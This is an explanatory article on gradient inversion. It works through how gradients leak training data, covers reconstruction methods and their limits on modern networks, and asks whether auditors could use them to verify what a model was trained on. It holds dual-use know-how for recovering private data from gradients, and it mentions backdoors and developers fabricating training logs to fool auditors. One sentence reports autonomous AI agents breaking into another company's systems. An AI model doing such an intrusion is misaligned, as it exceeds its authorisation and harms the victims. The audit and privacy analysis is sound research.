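# What gradients reveal about training data, and whether auditors can use them to check how a model was trained

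## What is a gradient, and what would an auditor want from it?

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each entry shows how much the model's error on some data would change if that parameter changed slightly. At each training step, the software computes a gradient from a sample of the data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Because a gradient is computed from data, it retains traces of that data, and since the late 2010s researchers have, under some conditions, reconstructed images and passages of text from gradients alone. Nearly all of them have treated this as a privacy problem, since it could expose someone's photographs or medical notes to a stranger. But an outside auditor who wants to know what a company trained its model on might find the same information useful. Developers of the best-known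 models mostly keep their training data private, and outsiders have few ways to check what they say about it.

### One training step by hand

Take a model small enough to work out on paper. It estimates a taxi fare from the length of the ride and the number of bags:

fare = w₁ × kilometres + w₂ × bags

The two multipliers, w₁ and w₂, are the model's *weights*. Say they start at 1 and 2. A passenger with one bag rode 3 kilometres and paid €9. The model's estimate is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, which is €4 too low. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model is. Here it is the square of the error, which is 16.

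For this model, calculus gives each entry of the gradient as 2 × error × input. The entry for w₁ is 2 × (−4) × 3 = −24, and the entry for w₂ is 2 × (−4) × 1 = −8. The minus signs mean that raising either weight would lower the loss, and w₁ has three times the effect. The developer chooses in advance how far to move the weights by setting the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.01, the software subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, and the weights become 1.24 and 2.08. The new estimate is €5.80, and the loss drops to 10.24.

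Training software usually takes a *batch* of examples, computes a gradient for each and averages them. Suppose the batch also includes a second ride of 1 kilometre with two bags, costing €4. With the starting weights the estimate is €5, which is €1 too high, and the gradient is (2, 4). Averaging this with the first ride's gradient, (−24, −8), gives (−11, −2), and the weights move to 1.11 and 2.02. The average loss falls from 8.5 to about 7.3, although the loss on the second ride rises slightly. Someone who sees only the averaged gradient sees a blend of the two rides.

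A language model is trained with the same loop. Its inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the full details of one training run at the company Gensyn. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and the run took 80,957 steps over 400 billion tokens. The learning rate peaked at 0.00045, and for most of the run a batch held about 4.7 million tokens. That is at the low end of the usual range, which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, puts at 4 to 60 million tokens.

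The taxi example subtracts the raw gradient, but most large runs do not. Gensyn used AdamW, a common update rule that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to scale each weight's change. The change to the weights in any one step therefore depends partly on earlier batches.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Gensyn released one for every 100 steps, so consecutive checkpoints in the main part of the run are about 470 million tokens apart. The weights alone are not enough to resume training where it stopped. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that repeating a stretch of training also requires the update rule's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the exact position in the data.

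Developers usually train in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage on a very large body of general text, and *fine-tuning* is shorter training afterwards that adapts the model to a task or a style of answering. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 72 billion weights that was pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 14.8 billion, a little over one percent as many. The fine-tuning runs that Xia and colleagues audited are smaller still. They train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, in some cases for only 200 steps, so an auditor has far less to check.

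### Where gradients can be seen

In each training step, a forward pass runs a batch of data through the model, a backward pass computes the gradient, and an update changes the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a developer's training code divides into only these three parts.

A gradient is usually discarded soon after its training step. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, new gradients add to the old ones by default, so the standard training loop clears them at every iteration. A typical step in the main stage of Gensyn's run took 28 seconds. Keeping the gradients would take a lot of storage, since a single one for that model fills about 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Donaghy and colleagues do report the *norm* of each gradient, which is its overall length as one number. The median was 0.129.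 Later in the run, only two batches pushed the norm past 5, which made the software skip several updates as a precaution. They think these brief spikes may come from batches with unusually few distinct tokens or some other oddity. The norm may therefore give a faint hint about the data, but it comes nowhere near revealing the content.

An auditor who arrives after training will normally find no gradients. The auditor could compute new ones from a checkpoint, but that requires the training data, which is itself in dispute.

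In *federated learning*, by contrast, participants share gradients by design. Several participants, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. A central server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update on its own data, and the server combines the updates. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two common versions. In FedSGD, each participant sends the gradient of one batch. In FedAvg, each participant trains for several steps and sends the resulting weights, so the server receives only the combined effect of those steps. Most experiments on reconstruction assume one of these arrangements, so their results may not apply to a company training alone in its own data centre.

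Volunteers who train a model together over the internet also share updates openly. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights, exchanging gradients between their machines. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant trained for 30 steps, or roughly 12 million tokens, then uploaded the change in its weights to storage that the others could download from. Compression shrank each upload more than 146-fold, mainly by keeping only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, so the upload was a rough approximation of the change.

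The organisers of that run already used updates to check whether participants trained on the text they were assigned. A validator tested whether each participant's upload lowered the loss more on the assigned text than on random text. If the loss fell more on the random text, the participant got a negative score. The method comes from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes its use in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-weight model. It requires knowing which text to test, and an auditor of a secretive developer may not know that.

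How much an observer can learn from an update depends partly on what the observer is allowed to change. A *passive observer* only looks at gradients. The privacy literature calls such a server "honest-but-curious", and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) specifies that it may not change the model, the loss or the training procedure. An *active observer* alters the model. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the server sets some of the weights before sending the model out, choosing values that make the returned gradients easier to take apart. An auditor of a commercial run will nearly always be passive, because a developer is unlikely to let an outsider set weights in an expensive model during training. An active attacker's success is therefore weak evidence about what an auditor could do.

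Participants can also protect their data with *differential privacy*, the best-known formal protection. It guarantees that the result of training would be nearly the same whether or not any single example had been in the data. The software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, adds the gradients together, and mixes in random noise before it updates the weights. The maximum length limits each example's influence, and the noise hides what remains. Gensyn's run also shortened long gradients, but only to keep training stable. It shortened the gradients of whole batches and added no noise, so it offered no such guarantee. Differential privacy makes an auditor's job harder, because noise that hides one patient's record also hides one pirated article.

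### The attacker and the auditor

In the privacy papers, the attacker has no data but can trust the gradient, because the participant who sent it was training honestly and had no reason to fake it. An auditor may have the data but be unable to trust it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) assumes an auditor who receives the training data, the code and the saved weights, and whom the developer trusts to keep them secret. The auditor doesn't know whether these materials are genuine, and a developer who broke a rule would prefer to hand over a cleaned-up dataset. In the outsourced fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues study, the provider writes the training log itself and can enter plausible losses for steps it never ran. Sealing the log cryptographically prevents later edits but doesn't detect entries that were false from the start.

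In the taxi model, a false account can pass the auditor's check. Suppose the auditor holds the weights before and after the step, (1, 2) and (1.11, 2.02), and the developer declares only the 3-kilometre ride. The auditor repeats the step, gets (1.24, 2.08), and rejects the declaration. But if the developer instead declares a single invented ride of 5.5 kilometres with one bag for €8.50, its gradient is (−11, −2), exactly the average of the two real ones, and the declaration passes. Such a substitute is easy to find with two weights and much harder with a billion, but Choi and colleagues point to published methods for manufacturing data whose gradient pushes the weights in a chosen direction, so an auditor cannot dismiss the possibility. Similarly, if the developer hands over a gradient directly, it could have come from anywhere unless the auditor has matched it to the actual change in the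 weights.

An auditor also needs to recover far more of the data than an attacker does. Recovering one recognisable face from a batch of a hundred is a serious breach of privacy, but an auditor who recovers one page learns that the developer trained on that page and still hasn't checked the other 400 billion tokens.

Auditors may not get this kind of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that auditors keep asking for more and companies keep refusing, citing trade secrets and privacy. Their example is the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026),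 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### Four questions

People who want to know about a model's training data can mean quite different things by it, and a method that settles one question may be useless for another. Four questions cover most of the ground:

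1. Did the developer train on this document?
2. Did the declared data produce this model?
3. Did the developer use anything undeclared?
4. What kind of data was it, and how much?

An author or publisher typically asks about a particular document and supplies it. In *RepoMark* (2025), a programmer suspects that a company trained a model on their code. The auditor can see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, but not its weights, and compares those scores across slightly renamed versions of the code. Researchers call this kind of test *membership inference*. Gradients would provide additional evidence for it.

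A regulator might want to check a declaration, and so might a client who paid for fine-tuning and wants to know that the provider did it. Publishing everything is not enough to verify the declaration. Donaghy and colleagues note that computers round their sums, and that different machines round in different orders, so someone who follows an open recipe faithfully still ends up with slightly different weights. A small discrepancy might come from rounding or from data the developer left out of the declaration.

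Undeclared data is the hardest of the four, because the auditor does not know what to look for and a membership test needs a specific passage to check. There may also be very little of it, since a few data points can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Reconstruction would be most valuable to an auditor here, because it starts from the gradient and needs no list of candidate passages. However, it would have to work on batches of millions of tokens, possibly against the developer's wishes.

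Auditors who worry about what a model can do need to know what kind of data it was trained on, and how much. Choi and colleagues mention the total quantity of data, texts on exploiting software, and material meant to make a model safer. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer used large amounts of text on software exploits does not need to identify any particular page.

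## Why does a gradient carry information about the data behind it?

In the taxi example, each entry of the gradient was the same error multiplied by a different input, so a ride of 3 kilometres with one bag gave two entries in the ratio 3 to 1. Neural networks contain layers that behave in the same way, and most exact methods for recovering data from gradients start with these layers.

### A single example

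A *linear layer*, also called a fully connected layer, takes a list of numbers x and produces several outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the *bias*:

zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ

A *neuron* is an output together with its weights and bias, and a layer's *width* is its number of neurons. Training adjusts the biases too, so the gradient has an entry for each bias.

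Two facts give the gradient of such a layer. The backward pass works out how much the loss would change if the output zⱼ rose slightly. Call this number the *error signal*, δⱼ. And if the weight wⱼₖ rises slightly, zⱼ rises by xₖ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

gradient for wⱼₖ = δⱼ × xₖ

Raising the bias bⱼ raises zⱼ by the same amount, so the gradient for bⱼ is δⱼ. Each neuron's row of the weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by δⱼ, the neuron's bias gradient.

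Suppose a layer with three inputs and two neurons receives the input (1, 2, 3), and the neurons' error signals are 0.5 and −1. The rows of the weight gradient are then (0.5, 1, 1.5) and (−1, −2, −3), and the bias gradients are 0.5 and −1. Dividing either row by its bias gradient gives the input, (1, 2, 3). Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* that one neuron is enough to recover the input, provided its bias gradient isn't zero.

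The division recovers the input to that layer, which is the data itself if the layer comes first in the network. Many image networks instead begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only later. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) recover the input to the first fully connected layer by division, then work back through the convolutional layers one at a time. In some of those layers, they needed fewer than 5 percent of the constraints that earlier researchers had thought necessary.

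### Two examples

If we add a second example to the batch, with input (0, 1, 1) and error signals 1 and 1, its gradients are added to those of the first. The rows of the weight gradient become (0.5, 2, 2.5) and (−1, −1, −2), and the bias gradients become 1.5 and 0. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them would halve these numbers but change nothing that follows.

The second row now can't be used for division because its bias gradient is zero. The first row gives (1/3, 4/3, 5/3), a blend of one third of the first input and two thirds of the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that the shares in such a blend add up to 1. Some shares may be negative, since error signals can have opposite signs.

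The observer can still rule out some candidate inputs. Every row of the gradient is a mixture of the two inputs, so both rows lie in the plane that contains the inputs and the origin. In this example, the third number of every point in that plane equals the sum of the first two. The *span test* checks whether a candidate lies in the space that the gradient's rows span. The candidate (1, 0, 0) fails because its third number is 0 and its first two add up to 1, so it was not in the batch.

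Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) use this test in *DAGER* to recover text. They prove that, in a small enough batch, the true inputs pass and a random vector has zero probability of passing. Because computers round numbers, the test in practice accepts any candidate whose distance from the space is below a threshold. The vector (1, 0, 0), for example, is about 0.58 from the plane. *TIGER* (2026), a later text method, minimises this distance instead of using it as a pass-or-fail test.

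But a candidate can pass without having been in the batch. For example, (1, 3, 4) obeys the rule because it is the sum of the two real inputs. The bias gradients rule it out, because they require the coefficients on the two inputs to add up to 1, and here they add up to 2. The midpoint of the two inputs, (0.5, 1.5, 2), passes both checks. A batch made up of this midpoint and (0, 1, 1), with error signals (1, −2) and (0.5, 2), would give exactly the same weight and bias gradients as the real batch.

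So an auditor cannot tell from this layer alone which of the two batches the developer used. The rest of the network helps, because the weights, inputs and correct answers determine the error signals, and most invented batches would produce different error signals.

### Batch size against layer width

The general rule comes from writing the whole batch at once. Put the b inputs in a matrix X, one per row, and put the error signals in a matrix D, with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. The weight gradient is then

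G = D × X

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to show that the rank of G is at most b, however large the layer is. The rank is exactly b if b is no larger than either the number of inputs or the number of neurons, and D and X both have full rank (no example's inputs or error signals are a mixture of the others'). In that case, the rows of the gradient span the same space as the inputs, and an observer can find the batch size by computing the rank.

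The span test stops working with a bigger batch. Suppose the batch has three linearly independent inputs of three numbers each, and the layer has three neurons. The inputs now span all of three-dimensional space, so every vector passes the test. If the layer still has only two neurons, the result is worse, because the gradient's two rows span only a plane and the real inputs will usually lie outside it and fail the test.

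Inactive neurons don't count towards a layer's width. In one of Bouros and Liavas's image tests, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, fewer than the number of examples in the batch. The researchers could not reliably estimate the space of inputs to that layer, and their method did much worse than an older one on batches of 32 or more.

In a language model, each token enters the layer as a separate input, so b is the number of tokens rather than documents. The model's *hidden dimension*, the number of values that represent each token inside a layer, is usually a few thousand. If the gradient were averaged over the millions of tokens in one of Gensyn's batches, every input would pass the span test on such a layer.

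### Pulling a batch apart

Even when the batch is small enough, the observer knows only the space that contains the inputs, because there are infinitely many ways to split G into two matrices of the right shape. *ReLU*, a common step after a linear layer that keeps positive outputs and replaces negative ones with zero, provides another clue for finding the inputs. If a neuron's output is negative for some example, slightly changing its weights doesn't change the loss on that example, so the error signal is exactly zero. In an untrained network, about half the entries of D are zero for this reason.

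In the simplest case, a neuron is active for only one example. If the small layer had a third neuron with error signals of 0 for the first example and 2 for the second, its row would be (0, 2, 2) and its bias gradient would be 2. Dividing the row by the bias gradient would return the second example, (0, 1, 1), exactly. This case is rare in larger batches. If every neuron is active for a random half of the examples, the chance that a given neuron is active for exactly one example in a batch of 20 is about 1 in 50,000.

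SPEAR gets around this by looking at groups of neurons. It works in five steps:

1. Split G into two matrices, L × R, by a standard method. The true error signals are an unknown mixture of the columns of L.
2. Pick b − 1 neurons at random and compute the one mixture of L's columns that is zero at all of them. If a single example was silent at all those neurons, this mixture is that example's complete list of error signals, up to scale.
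3. Keep the mixture only if it contains many other zeros. A correct one is about half zeros, while a wrong one blends several examples and has far fewer.
4. Once there are enough candidates, choose the b of them that fit together best. The recovered inputs, run through the layer, should give negative outputs where the error signals are zero.
5. Use the bias gradients to fix the scale.

A random group of neurons is about as unlikely to work as a single neuron, but a layer of 200 neurons has an enormous number of groups to try. However, each extra example in the batch roughly halves the chance that a group works, so the search time grows exponentially with batch size. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average.

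Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on networks 200 neurons wide with batches of 20 images. They recovered 99 percent of batches almost perfectly, including photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, in under three minutes each. They gave the method no labels and no information about what images look like. At 24 images the success rate fell to 63 percent, because more searches hit the limit of two billion draws. Wider networks made the search easier, but the practical maximum was still about 25 images. Training the network first did little to hinder recovery. In a test with batches of 10, the search mostly took fewer steps on a trained network than on an untrained one.

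*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with an optimiser that searches for mixtures with many zeros. The optimiser minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which tends to push small entries to zero. The results below are for small colour images, and a batch counts as recovered only if the copies are almost exact.

| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
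|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different optimiser raised the last figure to 77 percent. The largest batch size with at least 95 percent success grew with the width, but more slowly. It was a tenth of the width at 200 neurons and under 4 percent at 4,000. The method can also work despite noise. With noise about as large as a typical gradient entry, it still recovered 75 percent of batches of 20, though by a looser standard of similarity.

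Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also use isolated examples in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. They recover one, subtract its contribution from the gradient, and look for another. In the small layer, an observer who has found (0, 1, 1) can run it through the model, compute its error signals at the first two neurons (both 1), and subtract its contribution. The first row becomes (0.5, 1, 1.5) with a bias gradient of 0.5, and dividing the row by the bias gradient now gives (1, 2, 3). Each subtraction can isolate further examples, and the process continues until every example is recovered or none of those left is isolated.

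In their passive test, with 1,000 neurons, they recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128. If every neuron fired on a random half of the batch, the process would almost never start, because the chance of a neuron isolating an example in a batch of 100 would be around 1 in 10²⁸. In practice, neurons fire unevenly, and some respond only to a few unusual images, which lets the process start. The tested network had random, untrained weights, so the result may not hold for a checkpoint from late in training.

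Li and colleagues treat the same problem as a hidden subset sum problem from cryptography, in which both the numbers and the pattern that combines them are unknown. Their solvers' running time grows roughly as the ninth power of the batch size, so doubling the batch means about 500 times as much work, though a faster method may exist.

### Reading the labels

Subtracting an example requires its label, the correct answer that training compares with the model's output. Labels are often easier to recover than inputs. An image classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. With the standard loss, the error signal for a wrong class is its probability, and for the correct class it is the probability minus 1. If the model gives three classes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the error signals are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the correct class has a negative signal.

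In a batch these signals add up, and positive values from other examples can hide a negative one. The negative sign usually survives, and *See through Gradients* (2021) relies on this. The sign shows that a class is present but not how many examples belong to it. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) lists the weaknesses of earlier methods: some assume that no two examples share a label, some need activations that never go negative, and others work well only on untrained models. The cascading method avoids the last layer. For each recovered input, it tries every possible label and keeps the one that predicts the observed bias gradients. If no label fits, the recovered input was a blend.

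### When does a gradient determine its data?

A gradient usually contains far more numbers than the batch behind it, but that doesn't guarantee that it determines the batch. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) show why in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*. A network with three inputs, a layer of 1,000 neurons without biases, and one output that is a weighted sum of the neurons has 4,000 weights, so its gradient has 4,000 entries. A batch of two examples, each with three inputs and a label, contains only eight unknown numbers. But if the neurons pass on their sums unchanged, the gradient depends on the batch only through the sum of the two examples' input vectors, each multiplied by that example's error. Every gradient entry is a combination of that sum's three numbers, which are too few to determine the eight unknowns.

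The taxi model is linear in this way, so one invented ride could stand in for two real ones. If the neurons square their sums instead, the gradient reveals at most the space that the inputs span, as in the span test. *R-GAP* (2020) calls different inputs that share a gradient "twin data". Such inputs partly explain why *gradient matching*, which searches for data whose gradient resembles the observed one, can reach different answers from different starting points.

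Common activations such as ReLU are nonlinear, which breaks these ties. Wang and colleagues prove that for a network with random weights, one gradient can be enough to recover the whole batch. Each neuron has its own random weights, so its gradient entry gives a different measurement of the batch. Combining the measurements gives an estimate of the products of every three entries of the input, summed over the batch with a weight for each example. (ReLU requires products of four.) Products of three are enough to identify a single batch, provided no input is a mixture of the others, whereas many different batches could give the same products of pairs.

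The proof of an efficient method requires the layer to have at least roughly as many neurons as the input has numbers, and the batch to be no larger than about the fourth root of the input's size. Quadrupling the neurons halves the bound on the error. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the batch limit would be about 20 images, though the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could change this limit considerably. The main experiments were much smaller, with two artificial inputs and 5,000 neurons.

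Wang and colleagues conclude that an attack is more likely to fail because of its search method than because the gradient lacks the information. So an auditor's failure to reconstruct a document is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. But the theorem assumes random weights, and an auditor would usually be working with trained ones. For arbitrary weights, the general reconstruction problem is NP-complete even with a single example, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Division avoids this difficulty only because a linear layer with a bias has such a simple gradient.

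## How much of an image can be recovered from a gradient?

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, so an observer usually cannot recover the image by division. Researchers instead start with a guessed image, compute the gradient it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. Between 2019 and 2021 this method, called gradient matching, progressed from recovering thumbnails to recovering recognisable photographs. When researchers later tried it on more modern networks under ordinary training conditions, it mostly failed.

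### Guess, compare, adjust

The observer needs the gradient, the model's weights at that step, and the code that defines the model. The search then goes as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the model and compute its gradient.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the observed one.
4. Work out how that distance would change if each pixel changed slightly, and adjust the pixels to reduce it.
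5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops falling.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the data changes. If g(x) is the gradient that an image x produces and g* is the observed gradient, the observer looks for the x that minimises

‖g(x) − g*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The first versions searched for the image's label as well. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that an observer can read the label directly from the gradient, and later researchers have mostly treated it as known.

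The taxi model shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose an observer knows the first ride's gradient, (−24, −8), the weights, (1, 2), and the €9 fare, but not the ride's length or the number of bags. A guess of 2 kilometres and two bags gives the gradient (−12, −12), whose squared distance from the real gradient is 160. Changing the guess to 2.5 kilometres and 1.5 bags reduces that to 48.5. The real ride, 3 kilometres with one bag, reduces it to zero, but so does a ride of 2.4 kilometres with 0.8 bags, and the search could end at either.

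The observer can still choose between them, because a passenger can't carry 0.8 bags. Knowledge the observer has before seeing the gradient is called a *prior*. The simplest prior for images is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

### The first reconstructions

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) tried the search on ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier. Step 4 needs the gradient of a gradient, which doesn't work well with ReLU, so they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth function. They also removed the strides, which shrink the picture between layers, and left the weights random. They recovered almost exact copies, with a few stray pixels, of handwritten digits, house numbers, faces and small pictures of objects.

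The method worked on batches of up to eight images and on pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Even small batches needed a change to the search. The order of the images in a batch doesn't affect its gradient, so eight images have 40,320 equally good arrangements. Zhu and colleagues think this made it hard for the search to settle on a direction, and they fixed the problem by updating one guessed image at a time.

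In the same paper, adding enough noise to the gradient to block the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76 to about 45 percent. Setting the smallest entries of the gradient to zero worked better, and once more than about a fifth of them were gone, the recovered pictures were unrecognisable. Compression in the Covenant-72B run removed a far larger share of the entries, so this version of the attack would almost certainly fail there.

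Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, moved to realistic networks with ReLU and trained weights. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries information about the image. So they compared only the directions, and minimised

1 − cos(g(x), g*) + α × TV(x)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, which makes the first part zero. TV, or *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckled images. The number α sets how much that penalty counts.

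On a small untrained network with sigmoid activations, the older method was still far more accurate, scoring 46 decibels to the new method's 18 (higher means closer to the original). On a trained ResNet, the older method failed, scoring 7 decibels, while the new one reached 14 and produced recognisable pictures. Much of the gain came from using a different optimiser, and the smoothness penalty made little difference.

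Geiping and colleagues then recovered single photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, using trained networks of up to 152 layers. Two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but the image of a black swan was almost unusable. Objects often moved from their original positions, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. A capercaillie's feathers came out bluer than in the original, which would mislead an auditor who relied on them as evidence. This apparently happened because the search drifts towards features typical of a class in the model's training data.

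In another test, on a batch of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the objects in a few were still easy to make out. An observer may therefore recover some recognisable images from a large batch without being able to choose which ones.

In *See through Gradients*, Yin and colleagues (2021) recovered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from ResNet-50 gradients computed on batches of up to 48 images. They ran several searches from different random starts, aligned and averaged the results, and pulled each search towards the average. They also required candidate images to produce realistic means and variances at every *batch normalisation* layer, which uses these statistics to rescale values inside the network. The results were best when the observer had the batch's exact means and variances.

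With 48 photographs in the batch, some reconstructions showed fine detail and others showed nothing. About 28 percent were closer to their own original than to any similar photograph in the dataset. Matching a reconstruction to its original is easier than recovering a picture from nothing, because it assumes someone already has the original. But this test suits an auditor who suspects a developer used a particular photo library, since the auditor might be able to identify the right photograph even from a blurred reconstruction.

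*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that the early attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100 images. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found the published attacks impractical when participants update their batch-normalisation statistics during training, as they normally would, and built a new attack for that case.

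### Tests on modern networks

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Geiping and colleagues' method on 64 images from each of four datasets. Recovery got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and trained weights. Depth mattered so much that a single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 gradient than a batch of 64 was from a gradient of the shallower ResNet-18.

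Images are also harder to recover when labels repeat within a batch. In a batch of four small images, reconstruction quality fell from 22 decibels when all the labels differed to 14 when all four were the same. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, which makes them harder to separate in the search. Recovery is also harder from a trained network, because its gradients differ less from one image to the next.

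A failed attack is hard to interpret because the gradient may not contain enough information, the search may have got stuck, or the researchers may have chosen poor settings. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which they revised in 2026. A Swedish regulator's warning about a hospital project partly motivated their work.

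They first built a stronger attack, so that its failures would be better evidence that an image can't be recovered. In federated learning, participants often send the server their batch-normalisation averages along with the gradient. By default, the new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current batch's value. Earlier attackers used this blended average directly. But the server knows the old average, because it sent it out, so it can calculate the current batch's value. If the average was 2 before the step and 2.3 after it, the batch's value was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2 = 5.

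On a version of ResNet-18 with batches of 16 small images, this raised the structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low, but the measure is a poor guide at this resolution, so Valadi and colleagues also inspected the reconstructions by eye and found recognisable structure. They repeated every attack from many random starts, tuned its settings automatically, and chose target images that were easy to recover.

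Their second tool is a *feasibility probe*. It moves in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checks, at points along the way, how much a small step towards the image improves the match between the gradients. It then compares this with ten random steps of the same length. If the best random step often does better, a search that starts from noise has nothing to guide it towards the image. The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while one full attack takes about 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass.

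The probe requires the true image, so an auditor couldn't use it on unknown data. But an auditor with a checkpoint could run it on their own images to find out whether a reconstruction is worth attempting on that network.

Valadi and colleagues tested three object detectors, which find and label things in a picture. They gave the observer the correct labels and used only one image per batch. In training mode, all three attacks produced noise or a faint wash of colour. On average along the path, the best random step beat the step towards the true image 97 percent of the time for YOLOv8-nano, 88 percent for RetinaNet and 91 percent for DETR.

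In *training mode*, a batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current input, so the rescaling depends on the image the observer is trying to recover. In *inference mode*, meant for running a finished model, the layer uses fixed averages. When the gradient was computed in inference mode, the attack recovered faint but visible structure from YOLOv8-nano, and no random step ever did better than the correct one. Seeing this required extra numerical precision, because the quantity being minimised varied by only about one ten-billionth along the whole path. At ordinary precision, the attack would have failed and the network would have looked safe.

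They then tried five modern classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs, again with one image per batch. Only Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, allowed partial recovery, limited to rough shapes and colours. With two images per batch, the Swin-T reconstructions were almost entirely noise. The table summarises the main results.

| Network | Conditions | Could they recover the image? |
|---|---|---|
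| Swin-T | One photograph | Partly |
| Swin-T | Two photographs | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | One photograph | No |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted for small images | One small image | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, adapted for small images | One small image | No |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | Training mode | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Training mode | No |
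| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Inference mode | Yes |
| YOLOv8-nano | Training mode | No |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference mode | Faintly |
| RetinaNet and DETR | Either mode | No |

Small design choices can decide the outcome. The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth and width and differ only in the order of operations inside each block. SwinV2-T resisted reconstruction on full-size photographs, but not after the researchers adapted its first layers for 32-by-32-pixel images. Experiments on small images are therefore a poor guide to results on large ones.

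Valadi and colleagues conclude that gradient matching without learned priors is unlikely to recover images from modern classifiers and detectors in their usual configurations, even when the batch contains a single image. Recovery would be harder for an auditor of a commercial run, because the batches would be large and the developer might not disclose the labels.

Their evidence that the attacks fail is stronger than their explanation of why. They think the gradients mostly lack the necessary information, at least in a form that matching can extract. Wang and colleagues, who studied networks with random weights, blamed the search instead. The probe supports the first view for the detectors in training mode, where the search has almost no guidance. It doesn't settle the question for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, because in the small-image versions of these models the step towards the true image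 nearly always beat the random steps, yet the attack still failed.

The researchers started some searches from the true image with noise added. For the resistant networks, the final image was only about as good as the starting one. The researchers suspect this is because many different images produce nearly the same gradient, but their experiments don't rule out that a better search method would do better.

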